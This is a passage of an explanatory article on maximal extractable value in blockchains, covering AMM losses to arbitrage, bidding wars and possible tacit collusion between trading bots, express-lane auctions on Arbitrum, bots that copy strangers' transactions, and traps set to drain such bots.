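One such change is to auction the right to arbitrage. In the earlier example, the first bot to reach the pool gained 122 USDC. If the pool sold the right to trade first, competing bots should bid nearly that much, and the pool's owners would receive the winning bid. Bots already pay for this privilege, but they pay the builders. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) estimates that most arbitrageurs who deal with a single builder typically keep between 20 and 40 per cent of their revenue, and that independent ones keep between 30 and 70 per cent. One arbitrageur seems to have paid its builder more than it earned. An auction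 could fail if too few bots bid, as in MakerDAO's auctions of March 2020. Milionis and colleagues list several groups that are designing AMMs to reduce or eliminate LVR, but give no results for them.

A pool can instead raise its fee when prices are volatile and lower it when they are calm. *Dynamic Fee for Reducing Impermanent Loss in Decentralized Exchanges* (2025) tests fees that adjust with each block, with each trade or with an outside price, and finds that all three leave owners better off than a fixed fee. But it measures this by impermanent loss, which Milionis and colleagues advise against because it mixes the cost of outdated prices with changes in the tokens' value. A higher fee also drives away some of the ordinary traders whose fees provide the owners' income. And if the fee follows an outside price, the owners have to trust whoever supplies it, as Aave's lenders did when its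 contracts overvalued the KelpDAO thief's tokens.

In Uniswap's version 4, whoever creates a pool makes such choices. The creator can attach a *hook*, extra code that runs when somebody trades or changes the pool's liquidity and that can, for instance, set the fee. Sadeghi and colleagues did not measure the effect of hooks, but their figures show that programmability has not protected owners in general, since the version 4 pools in the table did worse than version 3 pools with the same fee. Hooks also make the commitment harder to read, because each hook is a separate program that somebody has to check, whereas all version 2 pools use the same formula.

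### Weighing the losses against the service

Arbitrage costs the owners money, but it keeps the pool useful because nothing else brings the pool's price back into line with the market. In the pool that Ladóczki and colleagues studied, about 30 per cent of the trading met strict tests for arbitrage with outside exchanges, and their model suggests that the true share is higher. An ordinary fund pays a manager to adjust its holdings as prices change, whereas an AMM lets strangers do this and keep the profit. *Mandate without Managers* (2026) finds that LVR minus fee income can cost about as much per year as a comparable conventional fund charges. By that standard the losses are an ordinary business expense, although investors in a fund know the charge in advance.

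In return, anyone can trade at any hour without opening an account or handing their tokens to a company, and anyone can start a market in a token that no exchange will list. Bots also rely on these markets. One that liquidates a bad loan can repay a flash loan in the same transaction only because some pool is certain to buy the collateral at that moment, which no human dealer could credibly promise. People clearly value the service, since trading on Uniswap alone has passed $4.4 trillion, by Sadeghi and colleagues' count.

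Sandwich trades are harder to justify, because the victim gets nothing in exchange and the pool's price ends up roughly where it would have been anyway. Traders can avoid most of them by hiding their orders, and the AMM works just as well when they do. A pool's owners have no similar protection, because a pool that hid its price or refused some customers would no longer be a market open to everyone.

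A commitment to trade with anyone also doesn't guarantee a good price. If losses led owners to withdraw nine tenths of the pool in the example, it would hold 10 ETH and 20,000 USDC. It would still be open at all hours, but 10,000 USDC would buy only 3.33 ETH instead of 4.76.

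## Bidding wars between bots, and the restraint that emerged in them

When an AMM's price falls behind the market, several bots may see the same profit, but only the bot whose transaction reaches the pool first collects it. On early Ethereum, bots competed to be first by publicly outbidding one another. Daian and colleagues recorded these bidding wars and argued that the bots were becoming more restrained. Their study is the best early evidence of tacit cooperation between bots, in which rivals learn restraint through repeated interaction, without any agreement.

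These bots could see each other's bids but not the private code that set them, so each could only respond to what its rivals did, as in tit for tat.

### An auction in which the loser also pays

Miners usually put the transactions with the highest gas prices first, so a bot could move ahead by replacing its pending transaction with one that offered a higher gas price. Daian and colleagues call repeated outbidding between rival bots a *priority gas auction*. The auction ended when a miner produced the next block, which happened at unpredictable times, about every 15 seconds on average. The miner normally included the loser's transaction too. It failed because the opportunity had gone, but the loser still paid for the gas it had used.

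The blockchain keeps only the final version of each transaction, so Daian and colleagues had to watch the bidding live. They modified Ethereum's software to log pending transactions and ran it on six computers around the world for nine months. They collected more than 708 million observations of suspected arbitrage bots. The number of bids was much smaller, because many computers passed on each transaction, and the log often recorded it hundreds of times.

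In one of these auctions, two bots competed over the misplaced decimal point of November 15, 2018. Both opened at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas. One made 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other 43 bids in 12.1 seconds. The table shows the bids that ended up in the block.

| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Bids made | 42 | 43 |
| Gas price in the block | 134.02 gwei | 133.76 gwei |
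| Gas used | 113,265 | 33,547 |
| Fee paid | 0.0152 ether ($5.13) | 0.0045 ether ($1.52) |

The winner took in about 0.79 ether, or $267, so the auction cost it very little. This was partly luck, because the miner seems to have fixed the block's contents about five seconds after the first bid. The bots couldn't know this and went on bidding for more than eight seconds. The last bid was 8,856 gwei, which at the winner's gas use would have cost 1.00 ether, more than the 0.79 ether prize.

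Such a bid can still make sense. If the bot had stopped at its previous bid of 7,701 gwei and lost, it would have paid about 0.26 ether and received nothing. Winning at 8,856 gwei would have reduced its net loss to 0.21 ether. Game theorists call this trap the *dollar auction*, in which people who must pay even when they lose can end up bidding more than a dollar for a dollar.

### Three ways to bid

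The winner is the bot with the highest bid when the miner fixes the block. Each bot therefore aims to lead for as much of the auction as possible while raising the price as little as possible. Daian and colleagues describe three strategies.

A bot that uses *blind raising* increases its own bid on a fixed schedule, often by 12.5, 21 or 70 per cent at a time, regardless of what its rival bids. This works against a slow opponent. If the rival needs 0.3 seconds to detect a bid and the blind raiser bids every 0.2 seconds, each bid has been replaced by the time the rival responds to it.

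A bot that uses *counterbidding* waits until its rival overtakes it, then outbids the rival by the smallest amount the network allows. This suits a fast bot because it can regain the lead almost as soon as it loses it. Speed was therefore valuable, and the bots' response times fell substantially during the study.

In the *cooperative* strategy, two bots take turns at set intervals, and each raises its bid by the smallest permitted amount. If either bids out of turn or raises too much, the other punishes it by immediately bidding so high that neither can make a profit. Game theorists call this threat a *grim trigger*. The pattern can develop through the bidding itself, without any discussion between the bots' owners.

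The size of each raise matters because raises compound. Twelve raises of 12.5 per cent multiply a bid by about four, while twelve raises of 70 per cent multiply it by almost 600.

### Why the threat can hold bids down

Daian and colleagues prove that, under conditions like those they measured on Ethereum, two bots that both follow the cooperative strategy can be in a Nash equilibrium. In their data, bids came about 0.4 seconds apart and a bot needed roughly 0.1 seconds to notice its rival's bid. Since blocks arrived at random, about 15 seconds apart on average, the probability that one arrives within t seconds is

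1 − e^(−t/15).

A bot that bids out of turn profits only if the block arrives before its rival responds. If the rival takes 0.1 seconds to respond, the probability is 0.7 per cent. If the bot waits instead, it can expect many turns in the lead, each lasting 0.4 seconds. If the auction is still running when a turn begins, there is a 2.6 per cent chance that a block arrives during that turn.

Suppose the prize is $100 and bidding starts at about $14, which leaves each bot about 17 raises before the fee uses up the prize. If we ignore what losers pay, waiting is worth about $17 to the bot that bids second, while bidding out of turn is worth less than $1. Restraint fails if the bots react too slowly. If they took turns every two seconds and needed three seconds to respond, a cheat would have an 18 per cent chance of winning before any punishment, and in the model cheating would sometimes be profitable.

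The theorem shows that restraint is possible, but not that the bots practised it. It also assumes that each bot knows the other's strategy and delay. The threat to destroy the prize isn't a credible commitment like the ones a contract can make, because a bot whose rival had bid out of turn might do better to carry on bidding normally, and its owner could rewrite its private program at any time.

### Restraint or a software setting

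The main evidence of restraint is that the bots' raises became smaller. Over the study, the typical raise in an auction converged on two levels, 12.5 and 15 per cent. Winners of contested auctions also kept most of the revenue on average. Across 138,948 profitable trades, the median bot kept 65 per cent of the opportunity's value, but most of those trades were uncontested.

Daian and colleagues claim only that the bots were moving towards a more cooperative state, which their model approximates. They "don't claim perfect cooperation", in which two bots would agree in private who takes each opportunity and the winner would need only one bid. Some of the uncontested trades may have come from such agreements, but the blockchain doesn't show whether they did.

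A simpler explanation for the 12.5 per cent is that it was the default minimum raise in Parity, then the most common software for running an Ethereum computer. Computers using that setting would not pass on a bid with a smaller raise. A counterbidding bot that was not cooperating would also raise by the minimum, to avoid overpaying. The convergence is therefore as consistent with selfish learning as with restraint. The cluster at 15 per cent fits neither explanation neatly, since a bot designed to raise as little as possible had no obvious reason to exceed the minimum.

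Smaller raises don't necessarily mean lower fees either. Four or five raises of 12.5 per cent increase a bid about as much as one raise of 70 per cent, and the bots made more raises per auction as they became faster. In the decimal-point auction, both bots raised their bids by an average of 15 per cent at a time and still bid more than the prize was worth.

Better evidence would come from the timing of bids and from bots punishing rivals. Daian and colleagues describe bots that slowly alternated their raises, which fits the cooperative strategy better than it fits a race. But they report no case in which a bot punished a rival for bidding out of turn. Their data make it likely that bots learned not to waste money on large raises, but don't establish whether fear of retaliation played any part.

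### Sealed bids

Daian and colleagues expected open bidding to give way to sealed bids once Ethereum adopted proof of stake, in which validators replaced miners. Validators can know in advance when their turn to add a block will come, so they can accept bids over private channels. Blocks also arrive on a predictable schedule, so even in a public auction a bot could wait until the last moment to bid, when rivals have no time to respond. The change actually began in 2021, before proof of stake, with a private auction run by Flashbots.

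The grim trigger cannot work within a single sealed-bid auction, because neither bot can see the other cheat in time to punish it. Suppose an opportunity is worth $100 to whichever of two bots wins it, and each must submit one hidden bid. If one plans to bid $60, the other can win with $61, and the same reasoning applies until both bid almost $100.

Recent data partly confirm this prediction. In *Open vs. Sealed*, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) studied 2.2 million bot transactions that passed through three private auction services on Ethereum between September 2024 and August 2025. The transactions were worth $168.5 million before the bots paid for their place in the block. On average, sandwich bots paid 95 per cent of their transactions' value for that place, bots that traded on price differences between exchanges paid 67 per cent, and liquidation bots paid 68 per cent.

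Arbitrage bots therefore still kept about a third. Adadurov and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that few competitors have the equipment and speed for this work, rather than that the bots were showing restraint. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) cites a finding that eleven operators account for more than 80 per cent of the arbitrage identified on Ethereum, and the largest two for 49.2 per cent.

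With so few competitors, whoever runs the auction has to weigh higher revenue against the risk of collusion. *Open vs. Sealed* uses simulations to compare the usual sealed auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, with an open auction with rising bids and a sealed auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bots that compete for the same opportunity tend to value it similarly, and when this similarity was moderate, both alternatives brought in 14 to 28 per cent more than the usual format. For the transactions in the data, that is $10 million to $18 million, which is an upper bound because the model assumes that all bidders are alike. The paper still recommends the usual format where collusion is a serious risk, because the same few bots meet repeatedly and open bidding lets them react to one another.

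Bidders seem to have cooperated in at least one other open blockchain auction. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (2025) cites evidence that bidders on Polkadot, a network that auctioned places for other blockchains, took turns to avoid bidding against each other, which lowered what they paid. However, they were competing for long-term places on the network, not for trades that last seconds.

Sealing the bids creates another problem, because the builder who receives them can copy a winning opportunity. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026), by the same group, models this risk.

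### Two firms and a reseller on Arbitrum

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Arbitrum, a network that introduced a sealed-bid auction called Timeboost in April 2025. Each minute, the auction sold one bidder an express lane, which let that bidder's transactions through at once while everyone else's waited 200 milliseconds. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, or a minimum set by Arbitrum (the *reserve price*) if nobody else bid. Arbitrum also published past bids, so rivals could study one another's behavior before bidding again.

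Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, won almost all the early auctions and used the lane mainly to profit from price gaps between exchanges on Arbitrum and exchanges elsewhere. They competed seriously, although each had to guess what the coming minute would be worth. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) estimates that in August 2025 the two firms made about $1.07 million from express-lane trades and paid about $579,000 for the lane.

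A third company, Kairos, bought the lane and resold access to it. Kairos had few customers until February 12, 2026, when Wintermute and Selini largely stopped bidding against each other and began to send their trades through it. Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026) tracked the auction through this change in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*.

| Period in 2026 | Reserve price (ether) | Rounds won by Kairos | Price paid as a share of the top bid (median) |
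|---|---|---|---|
| February 1–12 | 0.001 | 1.4% | 62.7% |
| February 12–18 | 0.001 | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| February 18–25 | 0.0075 | Almost no bids | – |
| February 25 – March 12 | 0.001 | 78.4% | 14.8% |

When Arbitrum raised the reserve price, bidding almost stopped, and only 194 one-minute rounds in a week received a bid. After Arbitrum lowered it again, all three companies bid in 85 per cent of rounds, more often than before the increase. But Wintermute and Selini mostly bid close to the reserve price, while Kairos bid several times as much and usually won, so the frequent bidding did not mean that competition had recovered.

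For about a day in February, an outsider whose identity and motive are unknown showed how easily the low prices could be disrupted. The bidder, whose address begins with the digits of pi, repeatedly bid 0.00397 ether, just under the 0.004 that Kairos was bidding in nearly every round. It later dropped to a lower fixed bid. It won only 13 rounds but set the price in 1,238, so Kairos had to pay much more.

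Öz and colleagues consider three reasons why resale might have succeeded. Kairos could have divided each minute among bots that valued different moments, or it could have let bots decide with fresher information. Either should have increased total profits, and the first should also have brought in new kinds of bots. The third possibility is that Kairos let the two main rivals stop bidding against each other, in which case the same firms would earn similar profits while Arbitrum received less. The data fit this last explanation best. Trading profits stayed broadly similar, and Arbitrum's auction income fell from 12.5 to 6.7 per cent of the profits made in the express lane.

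That doesn't prove the firms colluded. Öz and colleagues observed no agreement, and they describe Kairos as a possible hub for coordination, whether or not it intended to be one. They also can't tell who benefited. Kairos paid $151,302 for the lane over the period, but only $8,001 in payments from its customers appeared on the blockchain. If Wintermute and Selini paid Kairos, they evidently did so privately.

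There is also an innocent reason to prefer Kairos. Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, calculate that winners used the lane in only about 11 per cent of the blocks in their minute. They attribute the change to a new Kairos service, built for the two firms' kind of trading, that let the firms pay by the transaction instead of by the minute. Each firm could have switched for this reason without expecting the other to follow. But both switched on the same day, which is harder to explain by convenience alone unless the service became available to both at that moment.

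The effect on Arbitrum was the same either way. In the 494,608 auctions that Messias and Ferreira Torres examined, three companies won 99.74 per cent, and half the rounds had at most two bids. After Kairos took over, the average price paid per round fell from $10–$30 to $5.65. In *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026), Offchain Labs introduced a reserve price that would be recalculated every minute, starting in late April.

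In September 2026, Arbitrum's token holders voted to replace Timeboost with priority gas auctions. Unlike in the auctions of 2018, bots can't see each other's bids, because transactions wait in a private mempool. The network sorts transactions by fee every 125 milliseconds. *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the proposal behind the vote, argues that this makes collusion "structurally harder" because bots compete over every transaction instead of once a minute. This is plausible, since rivals would have to restrain themselves across far more auctions and a newcomer could compete for a single trade without paying for a whole minute. But the firms that dominated Timeboost can still take part and learn from published results.

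It will be hard to tell from fees alone whether bots are restraining their bids. In July 2025, Base replaced each two-second priority gas auction with ten lasting 200 milliseconds each. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* (Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili, 2026) compared 3,032 bot addresses with 8,053 similarly active ones and estimated that the change cut bots' priority fees by 59 per cent of their earlier average. The paper's explanation involves no collusion. In its model, a shorter auction leaves less time for competitors to arrive, so the winner needs to add less to the minimum fee. If fees on Arbitrum turn out to be low, its 125-millisecond rounds could be the reason, even if every bot is competing as hard as it can.

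## Bots that run strangers' transactions and copy them

In the bidding wars of 2018, the rival bots had usually found the same opportunity independently. Another kind of bot simulates a stranger's pending transaction and, if the result is profitable, sends a copy altered to pay the bot's owner instead. According to Paradigm's *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, Phil Daian, who led the study of the bidding wars, called such a bot a *generalized front-runner*.

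In Tennenholtz's theory, a player can read another player's program and respond to it but can't take that player's place, whereas a bot on Ethereum often can.

### Profit without understanding

Suppose a contract pays $1,000 to the first person who solves a puzzle. Ann works out the answer and sends it in. While her transaction waits in the mempool, a bot copies it, replaces her address with its owner's wherever it appears, and simulates the result. The owner's simulated balance rises by $1,000, so the bot sends the copy with a higher fee. The copy runs first and collects the prize, and Ann's transaction fails. The bot needs no code for puzzles because it only has to compare the owner's balance before and after the simulated transaction.

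Copying a transaction works only if the money would go to anyone who made the same request. If Ann withdraws her savings from a contract that pays only her, a copy of her request fails, and the bot learns this from its simulation before its owner spends anything. Ann can't protect the puzzle answer just by sending it through her own contract that accepts requests only from her, because the simulation also shows each call that her contract makes to other contracts. The bot can skip her contract and copy just the call that earns the money.

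### The $12,000 rescue

The best-known early case dates from 2020. A Uniswap user had mistakenly sent liquidity tokens, which represent a share of a pool, to the pool's own contract, and asked in a support channel whether anyone could recover them. Robinson, who worked at the investment firm Paradigm, realized that the first person to call the contract could take the money, because it would redeem whatever liquidity tokens it held and send the proceeds to any address the caller named. The tokens were worth about $12,000 and had been there for about eight hours.

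Robinson expected bots to copy a plain withdrawal request, so he and several engineers tried to disguise it. They wrote one contract that would withdraw the money only after a second contract had switched it on. They planned to get the activation and the withdrawal into the same block, so that a bot that simulated the withdrawal by itself would see it fail.

The disguise also led Infura, a service that passes users' transactions to the network, to reject the withdrawal because it looked certain to fail. After several attempts the team, worried about time, let the withdrawal slip into a later block than the transaction that switched on the first contract. Anyone who simulated the withdrawal could then see the profit, and somebody took the money within seconds. The team had hoped routing the request through a contract only they could use would give some protection, but it didn't.

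Finding the money required someone who understood Uniswap's code and thought about an unusual mistake, but a bot only had to simulate the rescuers' transaction once to take it from them. The title of the account Robinson wrote with his colleague Georgios Konstantopoulos comes from a science fiction novel in which anyone who reveals their position is destroyed.

A few months later, another group succeeded in a similar rescue, described in *Frontrunner Jones and the Raiders of the Dark Forest* (Ferreira Torres, Camino and State, 2021). The rescuers sent their transactions directly to SparkPool, a group of miners, instead of announcing them in the mempool. This hid the transactions from the bots, but the rescuers had to trust SparkPool not to take the money itself.

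### Counts from Ethereum's first five years

Ferreira Torres and colleagues measured how common front-running was by searching Ethereum's first 11.3 million blocks, from July 2015 to November 2020, for three forms of it. In *displacement*, the attacker's transaction runs before the victim's, and the attacker doesn't care what happens to the victim's transaction, as in the puzzle example. *Insertion* is the sandwich trade, which works only if the victim's transaction succeeds. In *suppression*, the attacker fills whole blocks with useless computation so that other people's transactions have to wait.

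To find displacement, they looked for pairs of transactions in which the first to run paid a higher gas price and its input contained nearly all of the second's input. They re-ran each pair in both orders and counted it only if the order changed what the two transactions did. They checked 100 random cases of each form by hand and found no false positives. The table shows their results, with profits after fees.

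| Form | Attacks found | Average profit | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 2,983 | $1,538 | $4.6 million |
| Insertion | 196,691 | $65 | $12.8 million |
| Suppression | 50 | $20,725 | $1.0 million |

Displacement was rare but earned far more per attack than sandwiching. One operator, using 16 accounts and three contracts, carried out about three quarters of the displacement attacks and made $4.15 million, about 90 per cent of the profit. The typical displacement attack earned about $159, much less than the average.

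The suppression attacks targeted lottery-like games in which the last person to buy a ticket wins if nobody else buys one for a set time. An attacker bought a ticket and then tried to stop anyone else from buying one before the time ran out. Only 13 of the 50 attempts succeeded. The others failed mostly because an ordinary player managed to buy a ticket in that time. At least three quarters of the attempts lost money, while one made $791,000.

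Sandwich bots reached each new exchange faster than the last. They appeared on Uniswap's first version three months after it launched, on its second version after two weeks and on SushiSwap after five days. SushiSwap had copied its code from Uniswap's second version, so the bots' owners could probably reuse most of their programs.

All these counts are minimums. In particular, the method could detect displacement only if the copier used its own contract, because a copier who called the target directly looks just like an honest user who happened to act first.

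### What a better copier could have earned

Traders soon began protecting themselves against simple copying by using contracts that only their owner can use. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) tests how much protection this gives. Its program, APE, first tries to copy a transaction by swapping the addresses. If the trader's contract blocks this, APE uses the contract's public bytecode to build a version that omits the owner check and sends the profit to APE's operator.

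An owner-only check therefore protects money already in the trader's contract, but not an opportunity in somebody else's contract, which any contract can take by making the right calls.

Qin and colleagues ran APE on all 431 million Ethereum transactions from August 2021 to July 2022, each time starting from the blockchain's state at that moment. Simple copying would have worked on 43,979 of them and earned $13.87 million. Replacing contracts would have worked on another 26,127 and earned $135.08 million, for a total of $148.96 million on Ethereum. The same method would have earned $42.70 million on BNB Smart Chain.

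The figure is simulated profit that nobody earned. The simulation assumes the operator is a miner who sees every pending transaction, including those sent privately, can always place its own transactions ahead of them, and has no competitors running the same program. It also assumes that traders don't change their habits after being copied. In practice, competitors and warier traders would have reduced the profit, so the total is closer to an upper bound than to a forecast. It isn't a strict upper bound, because APE can't copy a plan spread over several transactions and had to sell everything for ether at once, sometimes at a poor price.

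A hundred transactions account for 84 per cent of what APE gained by replacing contracts, so the total is also weaker evidence about ordinary traders than it seems.

| Source of the 100 largest gains on Ethereum | Transactions | Simulated profit |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on contracts | 29 | $73.7 million |
| Faults that nobody had reported | 14 | $30.2 million |
| Arbitrage and liquidations | 55 | $8.7 million |
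| Faults already reported | 2 | $0.8 million |

So about half of the $148.96 million would have come from copying 13 known attacks. Most of the profit from unreported faults, $28.6 million, would have come from a single contract that let anyone redirect the deposits passing through it. Nobody exploited the fault, so those deposits reached their intended destination. Qin and colleagues tried to warn the people behind the faulty contracts but couldn't identify them. By the time the paper came out, the contracts held no money that anyone could steal.

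APE took 0.07 seconds on average to prepare a copy, and a new block came about every 13 seconds. In a 26-day live test on Ethereum, it found 4,045 opportunities and had more than 99 per cent of the copies ready before the next block arrived. The researchers didn't send any of the copies.

All-or-nothing transactions make trade between strangers safe, but they also put the complete plan in one place, where a bot can copy it. One defence is to split the plan into several transactions, as Robinson's team did, so that no single transaction reveals all of it. The trader then loses the all-or-nothing protection, so the first half of an arbitrage might go through and the second half fail, leaving the trader with tokens nobody will buy at the price the trader paid. A plan that depends on a flash loan can't be split at all.

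### The sBOLD vault

In November 2026, several bots copied the same transaction in a theft from sBOLD, a vault belonging to the asset manager K3 Capital. Users deposited BOLD, a dollar stablecoin, and received shares in the vault. On 18 November somebody found a way to take out more than they had put in. According to CoinLab's *K3 Capital pauses sBOLD after exploit drains about $3.42M* (2026), the analysis firm Bitquery traced the fault to the vault's share valuation, which ignored small amounts of one kind of collateral and so sometimes priced the shares too low. In its own report, K3 blamed a failure in managing permissions when the vault converted tokens.

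The attacker could not empty K3 Capital's sBOLD vault with a single run of the exploit, which left money for others to take. After the first theft, bots copied the exploit and joined in. According to Bitquery's reconstruction, reported in CoinLab's *K3 Capital sBOLD hack* (2026), 97 transactions removed about $3.42 million in eight minutes and twelve seconds. A security firm raised the alarm about 16 minutes after the last transaction. K3 paused the vault 40 minutes after the theft began, when almost nothing was left (White, *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack*).

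The person who discovered the exploit got a small part of the proceeds. Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026) reports Bitquery's finding that one copying bot withdrew $1.91 million, or 56 per cent of the total. The original attacker's wallet and another that it had funded received about $520,000. The bots paid block builders about $1.78 million to get their transactions in first. Payments in one block reached 44 ether, about $77,000 at that day's price.

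The $1.91 million and the $1.78 million overlap, because the main bot paid a large part of what it withdrew to the builders. If the other figures don't overlap, that bot and the remaining participants together kept only about $1.1 million. The builders apparently kept little either, since K3 found that they had passed nearly all of the money on to validators, whom they pay for the right to fill a block. About half of the stolen money therefore seems to have gone to validators whose turn happened to come during those eight minutes. Radar Digital reports no evidence that any of these operators took part in the theft deliberately.

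Copying used to be much more profitable. In the displacement attacks that Ferreira Torres and colleagues found, the average fee was $14 and the average profit $1,538, so the copier kept about 99 per cent. Most copiers barely had to outbid their victims, which suggests that they seldom faced another copier. In the sBOLD case, 52 per cent of the proceeds went on payments for position. This fits the private auctions of 2024 and 2025, in which sandwich bots paid out 95 per cent of their transactions' value. However, one theft can't establish a trend, and an exploit that anybody can repeat in public is bound to attract more bids than an obscure opportunity.

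Simulation works equally well for everybody. Once several bots can copy the same transaction, none has an advantage in skill or knowledge, so they can compete only by bidding more for its place in the block. The money then goes to whoever controls that place. The person who found the opportunity has no better claim to it than the copiers do, and may have to outbid them to get anything. This is true whether the finder is a thief or a trader who spent weeks looking for a mispriced token. Traders have responded by sending their transactions privately, hiding what their contracts do and, in some cases, laying bait for the copying bots.

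### Copying a thief and returning the money

A bot can also save money from a theft by copying the thief's transaction and running it first. In July 2023, thieves took about $52 million from several pools on Curve, an exchange. An arbitrage bot belonging to an anonymous trader known as c0ffeebabe.eth got ahead of one of the attacks and collected $5.4 million. The trader then returned the money to Curve, according to Fortune (2023), which said the rescue "might've been just luck".

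The bot did the same thing as the one that emptied most of the sBOLD vault. The bot's owner chose to return the money. No contract required this, and Curve could not have known beforehand what the owner would do.

Of the 29 transactions from known attacks that APE could have copied, 12 came from people who said they were rescuing the money. These people sent 10 of the 12 privately to miners, evidently having learned from cases like Robinson's. If APE had been running with access to private transactions, it would have taken money from the rescuers as well as from the thieves.

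Qin and colleagues propose that miners, or validators today, should routinely copy attacks and refund the victims. In their simulation, this could have stopped 13 known attacks on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain. The main advantage is speed, because a validator's program could respond before the first theft took effect. People who hold emergency keys typically need about half an hour to stop an incident, and the sBOLD theft was over in eight minutes. Builders now fill most blocks, so they would be better placed than validators to do this.

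A practical difficulty with the proposal is that APE detects profit, not theft. It has no information about what a contract is for, so it can't distinguish an attack from ordinary arbitrage or a rescue by someone else. A validator who relied on it alone would have to take the money first and work out afterwards who should have it. That is easy after a large theft from a well-known exchange, but it may be impossible for thousands of small gains from anonymous contracts. The researchers ran into this problem when they tried to contact the owners of the faulty contracts.

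Victims would also depend on the goodwill of whoever holds the money. When a hacker attacked Makina, a financial service on Ethereum, a builder got ahead of the hacker and ended up with the funds. According to an article published by the exchange MEXC, users then had to wait to learn how quickly and on what terms they would be repaid. Its objection is that the ability to rescue money now lies with a few profit-seeking companies whose accountability is unclear. The objection is fair, but these companies can get ahead of a thief whether or not anyone approves, so rules could only change what they do with the money afterwards.

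Qin and colleagues suggest a bounty to encourage refunds, but leave its design to later work. After the sBOLD theft, K3 offered 15 per cent of whatever anyone returned. At that rate, a validator who has copied a $1 million theft earns $150,000 by returning the money and $1 million by keeping it, before any losses from legal action or a damaged reputation.

The offer is even less attractive to a bot that had to bid for its place. Suppose it withdrew $100,000 and paid $60,000 of it to go first. It can keep the remaining $40,000 or return it for a $6,000 reward. Even if its owner returns the $40,000, the victims still lose $66,000, including the reward. Competition among copiers therefore makes a rescue less likely and less complete, unless the validators also return the payments they received.

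## Traps set for bots, and the turn to hidden code

If a bot takes every trade that looks profitable, anyone who can make a bad trade look profitable can get the bot to take it. Traders began to exploit this in 2021, soon after sandwich trading became common. The bots sent them money, or gave them permission to take it, during normal operation, so the traders didn't need to steal a key or find a fault in a well-known exchange.

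### A token that short-changed strangers

In March 2021 Nathan Worsley, a trader and technology chief of the exchange LocalCoinSwap, published a token called Salmonella. It worked normally for Worsley, but when anyone else transferred it, only 10 per cent of the stated amount arrived, even though the contract's log recorded the full amount.

Worsley set up a Uniswap pool for the Salmonella token and ether, then sent purchases with a low fee and a high slippage limit. The low fee kept them waiting in the mempool, where they looked like ideal targets for a sandwich trade. A bot that bought first might pay 10 ether for 1,000 tokens, at the price set by the pool's formula, but receive only 100. Its attempt to sell 1,000 would then fail, leaving its 10 ether in Worsley's pool.

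The main victim was Ethermine, a group of miners that had announced its own move into this kind of trading days before. The trap took 68 ether from Ethermine's bots within a few hours and another 35 a few hours later. About 17 other bots lost smaller sums. CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich* put the total at about 130 ether, then worth $250,000, including the takings from a second token, Listeria. Worsley was unapologetic, and described the business to CoinDesk as "a game of high-stakes poker" in which the bots had been trying to take his money.

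The trap stopped paying within days, as the bots' owners learned to detect such tokens. A bot that simulated its own purchase and sale on a private copy of the blockchain should have seen the sale fail. The bots that lost money probably relied on something quicker, such as the pool's formula or the token's log. They also couldn't protect themselves by putting both trades in one all-or-nothing transaction, because a sandwich bot has to buy before the victim's purchase and sell after it.

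### Sixty-six impostor tokens

In June 2026 somebody set a much larger trap for jaredfromsubway.eth, the bot that had sandwiched Vitalik Buterin's tiny swap a month earlier. Simulating each trade would not have exposed the trap. Besides sandwiching, the bot looked for price differences between pools, including pools of tokens it had never traded.

Some of these trades required a *token approval*, which lets another contract move up to a set amount of the owner's tokens. The approval lasts until that contract has moved the full amount or the owner cancels it.

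The attacker built a fake market around this requirement. CertiK's *JaredFromSubway MEV bot Incident Analysis* (2026) counts 131 counterfeit tokens, 66 of which were used in the final theft. The tokens imitated *wrappers*, contracts that take in a real token and issue a claim on it, one for one. The real tokens were USDC, USDT and WETH, a tradable form of ether with the same value. The attacker then rigged the prices in several pools so that the bot could wrap its WETH, trade the claims and finish with slightly more WETH than it started with.

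The first trades worked as they would with an honest wrapper. The bot approved an amount, the wrapper took that amount, which used up the approval, and the bot made a real profit at the attacker's expense. *The Predator Becomes the Prey* (2026), a report by Blockaid, which sells protection against such attacks, describes one early trade in which the bot put in about 0.602 WETH and got back 0.603, a profit of about $2.

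In the later, larger trades, the attacker used a switch built into the scheme. When it was on, the wrapper paid the bot a small profit but left its tokens alone. This kept the approval open, so the attacker could take the tokens later. CertiK found that the attacker front-ran the bot by paying to have the switch turned on just before the bot's trade in the same block. The amount the bot approved for each wrapper rose from about 0.007 WETH at the beginning to 92.16 WETH, worth about $160,000.

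On 20 June a single transaction called all 66 counterfeits, 60 of which still held approvals from the bot. They moved 1,474.58 WETH, about 2.87 million USDC and about 2 million USDT to the attacker, roughly $7.5 million in all. Only the attacker could operate the counterfeits, so no other bot could copy the theft. According to BlockSec's *~$18M Lost* (2026), the attacker offered the block's builder 0.01 ether, about $17, to include the transaction. In the sBOLD theft, which anyone could copy, more than half the proceeds were spent on securing a position in the block.

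The published accounts disagree about how long the attacker spent preparing the trap. The Block repeats an early statement by Blockaid that it took several weeks. But according to the block numbers in BlockSec's reconstruction, the first bait trade came only about 21 hours before the theft, and CertiK also describes a wait of nearly a day. By CertiK's block numbers, the attacker began using the switch less than an hour before the theft. Blockaid counts 423 approvals in 42 transactions, but the wrappers used up the early ones immediately, so not all of them stayed open.

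BlockSec included a $15 million loss in its weekly total, probably twice the true loss. The $15 million figure came from an account on X that used the bot's name. The Block reports that this account had changed its name eight times and probably belonged to an impersonator. It also reports that no security firm had traced a loss larger than about $7.5 million. The bot's real operator has made no verified statement.

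### Why every trade passed the check

Let B be the bot's balance of some token, and let A be the total that outside contracts have permission to take from it. A profit check asks only whether B has gone up. But the outside contracts can use their permission at any time, so the amount the bot is certain to keep is

S = max(0, B − A).

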